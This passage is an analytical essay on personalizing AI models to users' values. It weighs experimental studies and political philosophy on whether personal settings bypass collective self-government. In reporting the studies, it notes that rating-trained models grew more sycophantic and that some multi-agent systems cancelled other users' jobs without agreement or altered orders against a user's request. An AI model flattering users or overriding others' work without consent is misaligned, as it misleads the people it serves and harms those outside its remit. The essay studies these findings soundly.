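Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's theorem does not carry over directly, because Arrow's voters rank separate options while a reward model produces a number on a continuous scale. The paper uses the theorem to motivate a weaker claim, that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. That claim is right, because someone has to choose, for example, whether to weight all raters equally or give more weight to people who rate more answers.

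But the paper's conclusion goes further and blames the "impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which neither Arrow's theorem nor the weaker claim establishes. A majority vote under published rules is principled, even though it isn't neutral between the majority and the minority. Arrow's theorem also gives personalization less of an advantage than it seems to. Gârbacea wants some limits to apply to every user, and people disagree about where those limits should lie. Somebody still has to combine their views, and the theorem applies to that decision if there are three or more proposals to rank.

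### Does anybody lose?

Gârbacea calls personalization "a genuine Pareto improvement", a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The argument is that users with minority preferences would gain a great deal while users who agree with the majority would lose nothing. Gârbacea's evidence is that personalized models scored 15 to 30% higher than others on the LaMP benchmark. This can't support the claim, because an average score can rise while some users do worse.

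*PRISM-X* is a better test because the judges were the people the models had been personalized for. The original PRISM dataset contains ratings of chatbot answers that 1,500 people gave in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, born in 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model. The second had further training on everyone's pooled ratings. The third had the same kind of training plus soft tokens for each participant. The fourth had no further training but received the participant's details in its prompt. Each participant had four rounds of conversation, including one about their values and one about something controversial in their community.

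| Model | Share of first answers chosen as favourite | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with personal soft tokens | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group's ratings. Fitting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100, possibly because people with different preferences also ask different questions, so a model trained on the whole group's ratings can adapt to the question without knowing who is asking. The sample leaned towards white, Western English speakers, and the gain from individual fitting might be larger in a group with less in common.

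Putting personal details in the prompt made results worse on average, so it must have left at least some users worse off. This doesn't show that the method can't work, because the prompts were not optimized and the models were small by current standards. The personalized answers were also shorter than the others, and participants strongly favoured long answers. After the researchers controlled for length, the penalty was no longer significant in people's choices and rankings. Still, the result shows that personalization isn't automatically a Pareto improvement. Even for the winning model, the averages don't show how many people would have been better off with the pooled version.

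The experiment also casts doubt on earlier research that used simulated people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, had GPT-4o play the 1,500 PRISM participants and produce about 110,000 judgements for them. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the returning participants, it got the overall order of the four models nearly right. But even when it could read a person's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their top choice 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing models in general but a poor guide to whether a model suits a particular person.

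### Which users a value profile fits

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* looked at values more directly. It chose 152 questionnaires that differed from each other as much as possible, out of 959 completed by Americans. It then created 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, and had a small Llama model answer a held-out set of them for each profile. Another AI model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The main measure is the correlation between how the values rank in the person's profile and how they rank in the answer.

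| What the model had to go on | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| The values most relevant to the question | 0.37 |
| The same, plus add-ons trained for those values | 0.52 |

Demographic facts were almost useless here, which strengthens the case against guessing people's values from the groups they belong to. Giving the model a few relevant values worked better than giving it all of them, so a provider may not need to show the model everything it knows about a user.

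The method fitted users worst when they put self-enhancement (status, power, achievement or wealth) first, and best when they cared most about helping and tolerating other people. The study suggests that training has made the model cautious and prosocial, which makes it harder to steer the other way. Personalization narrowed the gap a little. When the researchers grouped users by their top value, the best method raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.41 in the worst-fitted group and from 0.24 to 0.61 in the best-fitted group.

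It is less clear how much a reader would notice. In a check with 51 people, answers written for the most relevant values scored only 0.19 points higher on those values than ordinary answers, on a six-point scale. This check did not cover the add-ons, which had the strongest effect. The study measured only whether answers matched users' profiles, not whether users liked the answers or benefited from following them. Human raters also scored the strongest method slightly lower for logic than the unpersonalized model, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.1.

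### Five days of advice

Neither experiment examined repeated use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five daily 15- to 20-minute conversations about their relationships. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that had no memory, one that received summaries of the previous days' conversations, or one that received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant.

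Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and competent, and became more willing to act on its advice. Personalization did not significantly change how close they felt or whether they regretted sharing information, and it did not lead them to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Repeated use therefore seems to have mattered more than personalization. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from getting used to the task and the daily questions.

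A few differences did appear. The number of personal details people revealed rose in every group, but faster with the chatbot that remembered them. Those users did not report more intimate conversations than the others, so they may have been revealing more without noticing. The effect was small, and the researchers had not planned to test for it.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that the groups with no personalization and with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not, and its difference from the group with no personalization was statistically clear for experts and borderline for friends. The researchers guess that a chatbot using questionnaire answers feels like a machine, whereas one that remembers past conversations feels more like a person and can more easily replace one. If so, how a provider personalizes a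 chatbot could affect users' lives more than whether it personalizes at all.

### Risks to the user

A value profile is sensitive even when the user has filled it in herself, and an inferred one can be worse. Gârbacea warns that a system can predict someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences about style and content. A user in an authoritarian state who avoids choosing a Uyghur setting can't refuse an inference she doesn't know about, and the police may be able to demand that inference from the provider.

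Tailored answers may also be more persuasive. A system that knows a user cares about tradition can present a pension plan, or a political party, as the traditional choice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* acknowledges that its method could be used this way and that nothing in the method can prevent it. Akbulut and colleagues summarize two experiments that differ on the size of the danger. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. In *Tailored to you* itself, people with personalized chatbots were at first less inclined to take advice.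 The memory group had nothing to remember on the first day, so the wording of its instructions may explain this.

Flattery is the risk with the clearest evidence. In *PRISM-X*, the models trained on ratings were more sycophantic than the other two, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and behaved more like a friend than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to both traits. Each extra point of sycophancy raised a conversation's rating by about 2 points out of 100, even after allowing for length. Both the pooled model and the personal one showed these traits, so the cause is training on people's immediate reactions, which a provider could avoid by personalizing from written instructions. However, a personal model can also use information about the user to flatter them.

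The worry about entrenchment is harder to test. People revise their values partly because something challenges them, and Gârbacea fears that an assistant that always works from a user's present preferences will remove the challenge. A woman who told her chatbot at nineteen that she was devout might still be getting devout advice at twenty-five, after she has begun to doubt. Among the returning PRISM participants, 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still represented them. But those statements were mostly about things like honesty and tone, so they are weak evidence of whether people's views on religion or family would stay the same, and five days is far too short to find out.

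An averaged model also influences its users. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea proposes to keep personalizing but require some variety of viewpoints, partly because many users, if asked, would say they don't want to hear only what they already think.

### Bounds on personalization

The idea of personalization within limits goes back to *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues developed into their 2024 paper. They propose three tiers, each under a different authority. The law sets the outer limit, so nobody may personalize a model to incite genocide or produce child abuse material. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own rules. One might let users choose a chatbot with far-left or far-right values, while another might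 allow only centrist positions. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level, style and memory. A lower tier cannot override a higher one, much as OpenAI's Model Spec lets users change guidelines but not system-level rules.

Because the top tier is law, a personalized chatbot is still localized by jurisdiction first. The middle tier leaves much to companies' discretion. Kirk and colleagues expect business ethics, community norms, strategy and profit to affect where a company sets its limits. They call the choice of bounds a normative question and don't claim to settle it.

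Their tiers establish who decides, and Gârbacea adds a rule for what a user may decide, based on whom a behaviour affects. Style, tone and level of detail mainly affect the user, so she may set them freely. Factual accuracy, safety and content that harms third parties must be the same for everyone. Personalization needs safeguards in a middle category that covers value-laden topics, vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations. These safeguards include transparency, user control and a way to contest what the system has learned.

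Later work has also made the safeguards more specific. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. Akbulut and colleagues want users to be able to find and remove things they told the system earlier. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* asks for consent that users can withdraw, and for a notice when an answer is tailored to their values. How far a provider can honour these requests depends on the technique. A user can read her written instructions or her scores on 19 values and object to them. She can delete ten soft tokens, but she can't correct them, because they are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Splitting the reward into shared and personal parts helps somewhat, since it lets an auditor examine a user's deviation separately.

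Almost every question that makes localization difficult falls into Gârbacea's middle category, where the test of whom a behaviour affects is least helpful. If the woman in Berlin asks whether to move back to look after her father, the question is about her own life, and she has a good claim to an answer that reflects her values. But the answer also affects her father and the brother who may have to go instead.

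## Does personalization bypass collective self-government?

The brother has no say over his sister's settings, even though those settings may affect whether he has to move. This is ordinary within a family, since people have always had to live with the effects of advice that someone else took. It becomes a political question when most adults in a country have an assistant fitted to their own values and the assistants start to act for them. Everyone would then have made individual decisions that the country might never have made collectively.

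### The bypass argument

One can set out the worry in four steps:

1. Some values in AI systems shape life that people share, not only the life of the user who chose them.
2. The people who are subject to such values should decide on them jointly.
3. Millions of separate settings are not a joint decision.
4. So a provider that leaves these values to users' settings removes them from collective self-government.

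The first three steps are premises and the fourth is the conclusion, which also depends on the unstated assumption that people have not already decided collectively to leave the matter to settings.

### Settings that affect other people

Most conversations with a chatbot seem to count against the first premise. If a man asks how to pray, or whether to forgive his father, an answer that fits his own beliefs imposes nothing on his neighbours, and he still decides what to do. His decision may eventually affect them, as may the novels he reads. If every indirect effect counted, nothing would be private, and far too many people would have a say, as they do under the all-affected principle.

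The premise is much more plausible for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Suppose a landlord in Lyon tells his agent that he values traditional families and has it choose between applicants for a flat. An unmarried couple who apply are subject to that value, but they can't see or change the setting, and fitting their own assistant to their own values doesn't help them. French law forbids landlords to reject applicants because of their family situation, so here a collective decision already limits what the setting may do.

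Philosophers have had a similar dispute about self-driving cars. If a crash is unavoidable, the car may have to favour either its passengers or the people outside. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes three policies and defends the third: each owner chooses (a personal ethics setting), one rule applies to every car (a mandatory setting), or cars have no such setting. The case for a mandatory setting is that owners who could choose would mostly protect themselves, and everyone, including the owners, would then be less safe. Germany's parliament settled part of the question in 2021, when it prohibited self-driving cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics in an unavoidable accident.

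### A hundred households and their water

Everyone can get the settings they want and still end up worse off. Suppose 100 households share a well, and each has an agent that manages its water according to the household's own settings. Extra water for the garden is worth 3 to the household that draws it. Each extra draw also lowers the water table, causing a total loss of 5 that is spread equally over all 100 households, or 0.05 each. A household that draws is therefore 2.95 better off than if it had not, whatever the others do, so every agent that serves its user well will draw. When all 100 draw, each household gains 3 and loses 100 × 0.05 = 5, which leaves it 2 worse off than if none had drawn.

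| Households that draw extra water | Result for each that draws | Result for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.95 | −0.05 |
| 50 | +0.50 | −2.50 |
| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 |
| 100 | −2.00 | – |

All 100 households would prefer the first row to the last, but no household can reach it by changing its own settings. The agents are working correctly, since each does exactly what its user wants.

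Some users may care about their neighbours, and a well-fitted agent would take this into account. A household would hold back if it counted a loss to the others as at least 60% as bad as the same loss to itself (2.95 ÷ 4.95). If half the households feel this way, they end at −2.50 while the other half end at +0.50, so the households that held back may well be less considerate the following summer.

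A joint decision can let households keep their separate settings and behave differently. The households could agree to charge 5 for each extra draw and share the money equally. Most would stop making extra draws, which are worth only 3 to them. A household that needs the water for a home dialysis machine, and values it at 8, would still draw. Each of the others would lose 0.05 from that draw and get 0.05 back from the charge.

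Some values have the same structure as water use. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, discuss *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and favours. Roughly nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was common. An agent fitted to a job-seeker in Beirut might help him find a well-placed cousin, which makes sense for him as long as other applicants do the same. Kazeev and Phan argue that people generally want a fairer society than their own behaviour produces, and that an AI fitted to that behaviour would help keep things as they are.

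### One agent each or one agent for everyone

The water example assumes that agents act alone, but real agents can message each other and might work out a compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five leading models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted different things from a shared resource that could not satisfy them all. It compared a team, where each user had a separate agent, with a coordinator, where a single agent served everyone. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, with team agents that could communicate.

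| Shared resource | What counts as success | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

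In a fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing-budget task, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. In the group-order task, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67% of cases. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, at least one agent changed the order in a way that went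 against the request.

These results support the first premise, because the agents affected people other than their users. They are weaker evidence that people's values clash, because Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that left room for useful compromises, and much of the damage came from poor timing or from agents that failed to act. Different inputs can even help a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups running the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts and 7.25 when each saw a different number, because the agents no longer all made the same choice.

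The remedies in *Worse Together* matter more for the bypass argument than the failures do. When every agent in the code queue knew the release manager's order of priority and a team leader dropped the last item, the team reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, as long as they knew the order. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%. So separate agents can work well together under a common rule, much like the households with their water charge.

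Somebody still had to write the rule in each case. The researchers assigned a value to each job, and the release manager ranked the pieces of code. This is usually uncontroversial among colleagues, but people in a town would disagree about whether gardens matter more than swimming pools, and an agent coordinating everyone's water use would need an answer before it could start.

### What a majority may not decide

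Under the second premise, the people subject to the rule decide. The classic liberal objection is that they have no right to control some parts of a person's life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's independence is absolute in matters that concern only himself. He feared majorities and public opinion as much as governments.

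Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which majorities in several Muslim-majority countries supported the death penalty for leaving Islam, and they note that 67 countries criminalize consensual gay sex. If people chose chatbot values collectively, a man who had quietly stopped believing in his country's religion might have a chatbot that urged him to repent. Personal settings let him have a conversation that his neighbours would never have allowed, so for him, bypassing the collective decision is the main benefit of personalization.

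If the pressure comes from a government that nobody elected, personal settings don't bypass self-government, because the people aren't governing themselves. The settings may even help them do so later, since self-government requires being able to read criticism of one's rulers. The case is harder when an unbeliever's neighbours really would vote against him in a free election.

A defender of the bypass argument can accept Mill's point and still keep the second premise, which covers only values that shape shared life. The landlord's preference for traditional families is such a value because it denies other people a home, but the man's doubts are not. On this reading, the argument doesn't apply to most of what people ask a chatbot.

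People disagree about which matters are shared. Mill quoted the secretary of a group that wanted to ban alcohol, who claimed that the sale of strong drink violated his "social rights" by creating disorder and misery around him. Mill called this a monstrous principle because it would justify almost any interference. But the secretary wasn't obviously wrong about the disorder. A man's religious neighbours could make the same complaint about unbelief, which they may sincerely think weakens the families their children will marry into.

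Kazeev and Phan would rather set some standards for everyone than leave them all to voters or users. They think an AI should aim to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and otherwise adapt freely to local or personal values. These standards would guarantee the unbeliever true information about his legal position, whatever his neighbours thought. Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that nobody voted for the standards by arguing that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad norms. That is true, and it explains why a majority might be wrong about the unbeliever, but it doesn't establish who has the authority to impose the standards on a majority that rejects them.

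Personal settings are also a fragile defence. A state that controls the market can order a provider to remove an option, and past conversations can expose the users who relied on it. A constitutional right to freedom of conscience that courts enforce protects them better, but adopting such a right is itself a collective decision.

### Adding up settings

Someone might object to the third premise even on matters that everyone agrees are shared. A setting is a choice, like a vote. If we can add up millions of votes by computer and call the result a decision, we could presumably do the same with settings.

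Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known reason for doubt in *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. The 100 households' settings add up to the will of all, and they empty the well. If asked which rule they should all live under, the same households would choose to stop. They can sincerely give both answers because their settings cover only their own taps, while the rule covers everyone's.

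Rousseau's view is difficult for critics of personalization to rely on, though. He thought the general will emerged most reliably if well-informed citizens voted without communicating, since factions would distort it, and users who adjust their settings alone don't communicate either. His version of self-government therefore requires only that people answer a question about the common interest, which a provider could ask in a settings menu.

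Later writers have put more weight on discussion. In *Republic.com 2.0*, which *consumer / citizen* summarizes, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two kinds of sovereignty. Consumer sovereignty means that people get what they want, with their tastes taken as given. Political sovereignty requires "government by discussion", in which people give each other public reasons and may change what they want. Someone might let his own agent haggle ruthlessly with small shops and still support a law against such haggling after hearing from a shopkeeper, but his settings would record only the first preference.

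Sunstein worried that people who filter their news would lose the common experiences that discussion needs. The sociologist Michael Schudson thought this worry exaggerated, arguing in *Shaking Hands* that common experience also comes from everyday life, where it may even be growing. Neighbours with very different chatbots still use the same buses and pay similar rents. But people also need to keep meeting, and AI agents that do the shopping and argue with the landlord will remove some of the occasions for it. The press critic Jay Rosen took Sunstein's side. His *Democratic Time* describes consumer and political sovereignty as rivals for people's time and says that both need protection.

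*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews research in which participants in organized discussions learned more about the issue, often moderated their views, and became readier to accept results they had not wanted. A settings menu has none of these effects. Organized discussion is expensive, however, and citizens' assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members, so they leave out almost everyone. Enríquez and colleagues hope that AI can summarize, translate and moderate discussions among many thousands of people, while leaving the conclusions to the participants.

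### Zuckerberg's regional referendum

Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg proposed combining personal settings with something like a vote in a February 2017 letter, which Fortune printed in full (Ingram (2017), in *Here’s the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg’s Manifesto*). He admitted that people in California were badly placed to identify cultural norms around the world. He wanted each user to set their own limits on nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity. For anyone who didn't choose, the default would be whatever the majority in their region had selected, "like a referendum". Facebook would remove a post everywhere only if it went beyond the most permissive option, though it would also keep blocking content under its own standards and local laws.

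This plan is sensible for nudity in a user's own feed, because the matter is mostly private and a user who dislikes the regional default can quickly change it. It would probably annoy fewer people than a single worldwide rule.

However, it is a poor substitute for a referendum. Facebook would ask users what they wanted to see, then treat their answers as views on what others should see by default. With more than two options, there may be no majority. If 40% of a region choose the strict setting, 35% the middle one and 25% the permissive one, the most popular choice is strict, but 60% wanted something looser. If people prefer the option nearest their own, the middle setting would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. Facebook would have to decide which of these results counted as the region's choice, and it would also have to draw the regions.

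The plan fails when a post harms people who never see it. A Rohingya woman in Myanmar in 2017 could have hidden every hateful post from her feed and still been in just as much danger from neighbours who read them. Only the outer limit, which users did not set, could have protected her.

A more ambitious proposal would have AI systems turn people's values into a joint decision. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests training AI representatives on structured models of what their constituents value. When a company's AI planned infrastructure for millions of people, these representatives might negotiate limits on those people's behalf faster than any parliament could. This is a serious reply to the third premise, because the representatives would at least address the common question. *Worse Together* gives some reason to doubt that current agents could do this, since it found that they struggled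 even to order dinner. Even if agents became good at negotiating, the problem of authority would remain. Voters can follow a debate and remove the representative they elected, but users might not learn what their AI representatives had agreed until it was in force. *Full-Stack Alignment* treats legitimacy at that speed as an open question.

### Free association

Some libertarians would say that a joint decision isn't needed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a world of many communities that anyone may join or leave, each with its own way of life. No central body decides how people should live, and the result is legitimate because everyone chose their part of it. Kukathas's defence of groups that people are free to leave has the same basis. On this view, users' free choices would be enough to justify separate AI settings without a vote.

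*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* makes this reply more precise. An assistant that refuses to order meat restricts what its user can do with it, but it doesn't coerce her if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. Nor does a vegan supermarket coerce its customers, or a bowling club with an old-fashioned dress code its members. Coercion becomes a concern when one assistant is the standard way of shopping, in law or in practice, and is therefore hard to avoid. A government could therefore protect users by keeping many differently aligned AIs available, without asking the public to agree on the values of any of them.

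This is a good answer for a user who dislikes her own assistant. It doesn't help the couple in Lyon, who can stop using any assistant they like but will still have to deal with the landlord's. Nor does it help a household whose well is running dry. Free association works best when communities are mostly separate, as they are in Nozick's utopia. Nozick thought that people who impose burdens on others without their consent generally owe compensation, so he probably wouldn't have objected to the water charge.

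Free association therefore defeats the bypass argument only for settings that affect nobody but the people who chose them. For other settings, the third premise still holds. Being able to leave also gives users less real choice if the alternatives are similar, and little if they all have the same defaults.

### Deciding to leave a question to users

The conclusion still doesn't follow without the unstated assumption. Most democracies have chosen collectively, often in a constitution, to leave religion to individual conscience, and they haven't lost control of the matter by doing so. A parliament could likewise give adults a legal right to choose their assistant's outlook on faith, sex and family, and set common rules for agents that deal with other people. Users would then have separate settings because of collective self-government, and a later parliament could change the law if it worked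 badly.

A legislature that has done nothing is harder to interpret. It may have considered personal settings and decided to leave them alone, or it may not have noticed them. In the second case, nobody has deliberately given users the authority to decide, but the public hasn't permanently lost it. The public's control weakens gradually as people and businesses come to depend on arrangements that would be hard to reverse.

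The provider chooses which values users can adjust, how far they can adjust each one, and which defaults apply to people who never open the settings menu. According to the bypass argument, personalization transfers power from the community to millions of individuals, but much of that power goes to the company instead. Under Zuckerberg's plan, for example, users would have chosen points on scales that Facebook had designed.

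Facebook had already begun letting users vote on some changes to its rules in 2009, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012, the company asked users whether it should abolish the votes. About 670,000 people answered, and nearly nine in ten opposed the change. The threshold was then around 300 million, so Facebook abolished the votes anyway, as a company usually can with a democratic procedure it has set up.

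*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the PRISM participants' stated preferences, argues that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" because they define truth and appropriate behaviour for the whole world. It also suggests, in some tension with this criticism, that providers might benefit from personalizing answers to suit users who disagree. Personalization would reduce the companies' unaccountable power only if someone outside them helped decide which options users get, and the paper does also call for regulation and public participation.

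Some of the provider's choices can't be left to individual users. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that a model's basic safety rules, or an AI that runs shared infrastructure, require a single decision for everyone, and calls for a fair procedure to make it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic tried something similar. About 1,000 people contributed principles on an online platform, and the researchers condensed these into a 75-principle constitution. It overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it performed as well as the original on various benchmarks and was less biased.

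The participants worked on a common question, unlike people who adjust their own settings. But Anthropic recruited them, chose the platform and kept the right to decide what to do with the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) emphasizes that democratic control raises questions about institutions and procedures that nobody can answer just by collecting more feedback.

### Dividing the questions among units

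If some values belong to the user and others to a wider group, the obvious solution is to let different units decide different questions. The best-known model comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. Farmers around Valencia, for example, elect a water court. She called arrangements with many overlapping centres of authority polycentric, and thought they often worked better than a single centre because the people making the rules know local conditions.

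*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which users would adjust their own assistants within limits set by larger bodies. Communities and app developers would have more influence over the systems made for them. The companies that build the underlying models would set guidelines for everyone who builds on those models, and governments would regulate the whole arrangement. Leibo and colleagues don't expect people to converge on the same values. They argue that every decision about a shared system leaves some group disappointed, and that a society depends on keeping such groups involved.

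*Prompt Commons* (2025) develops one of these levels in detail, proposing that a city keep a public collection of instructions for the AI it uses in planning. Residents would propose changes and vote on them, and a public log would record every change. Anyone could appeal, with a target of 72 hours for a reply. In its tests, individual prompting tended to make the AI's answers less neutral, while collectively governed prompts restored a wider range of views. *Modular Politics* (2020) proposes that online communities build their own institutions from reusable parts and nest them inside each other. At the international level, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that states coordinate on dangers that threaten everyone, such as extreme concentrations of power, and let societies experiment with everything else.

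These proposals fit the cases above fairly well. The unbeliever would control what his chatbot says to him about God, the households would set their own water charge, and French law would bind the landlord's agent. The proposals run into trouble when two units claim authority over the same question. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes polycentric governance as giving each centre "defined roles and responsibilities", but someone has to decide what those roles and responsibilities are.

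Governments, users and providers are not neutral about which questions count as shared and which as personal. A government that dislikes criticism will say that political speech is a shared matter because it affects public order. A user will tend to think that his own agent's bargaining methods are private. A provider has a commercial interest in calling a question personal whenever a public rule would cost it money. *Prompt Commons* begins its list of rules by defining which places and groups may take part. This is the boundary problem again, but the dispute now concerns what Miller calls scope as well as constituency.

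Voting on how to divide the questions would not end the disagreement, because a vote needs its own rules. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* points out that even the most basic rules, such as equal votes for everyone affected, rest on values that some of those people may reasonably reject. Shachar's method has the same problem, since it presupposes some agreement on where to divide each area of law.

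Constitutional lawyers call the power to decide who has which powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, and even long-established systems have not always settled who holds it. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the European Union's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. Each court claimed final authority. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany and dropped them in 2021, after the German government gave assurances that it would respect the primacy of EU law. The question of which court had final authority remained open, but both sides could manage it through treaties, courts and elected governments.

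An AI provider has to assign questions to units before any comparable institutions exist. OpenAI's Model Spec already does this by specifying which instructions users may override. The company could at least publish its reasons for each assignment and let outsiders appeal. People like the couple in Lyon would need that right too, even though they are not customers of the landlord's AI provider and may not know that an agent rejected them.
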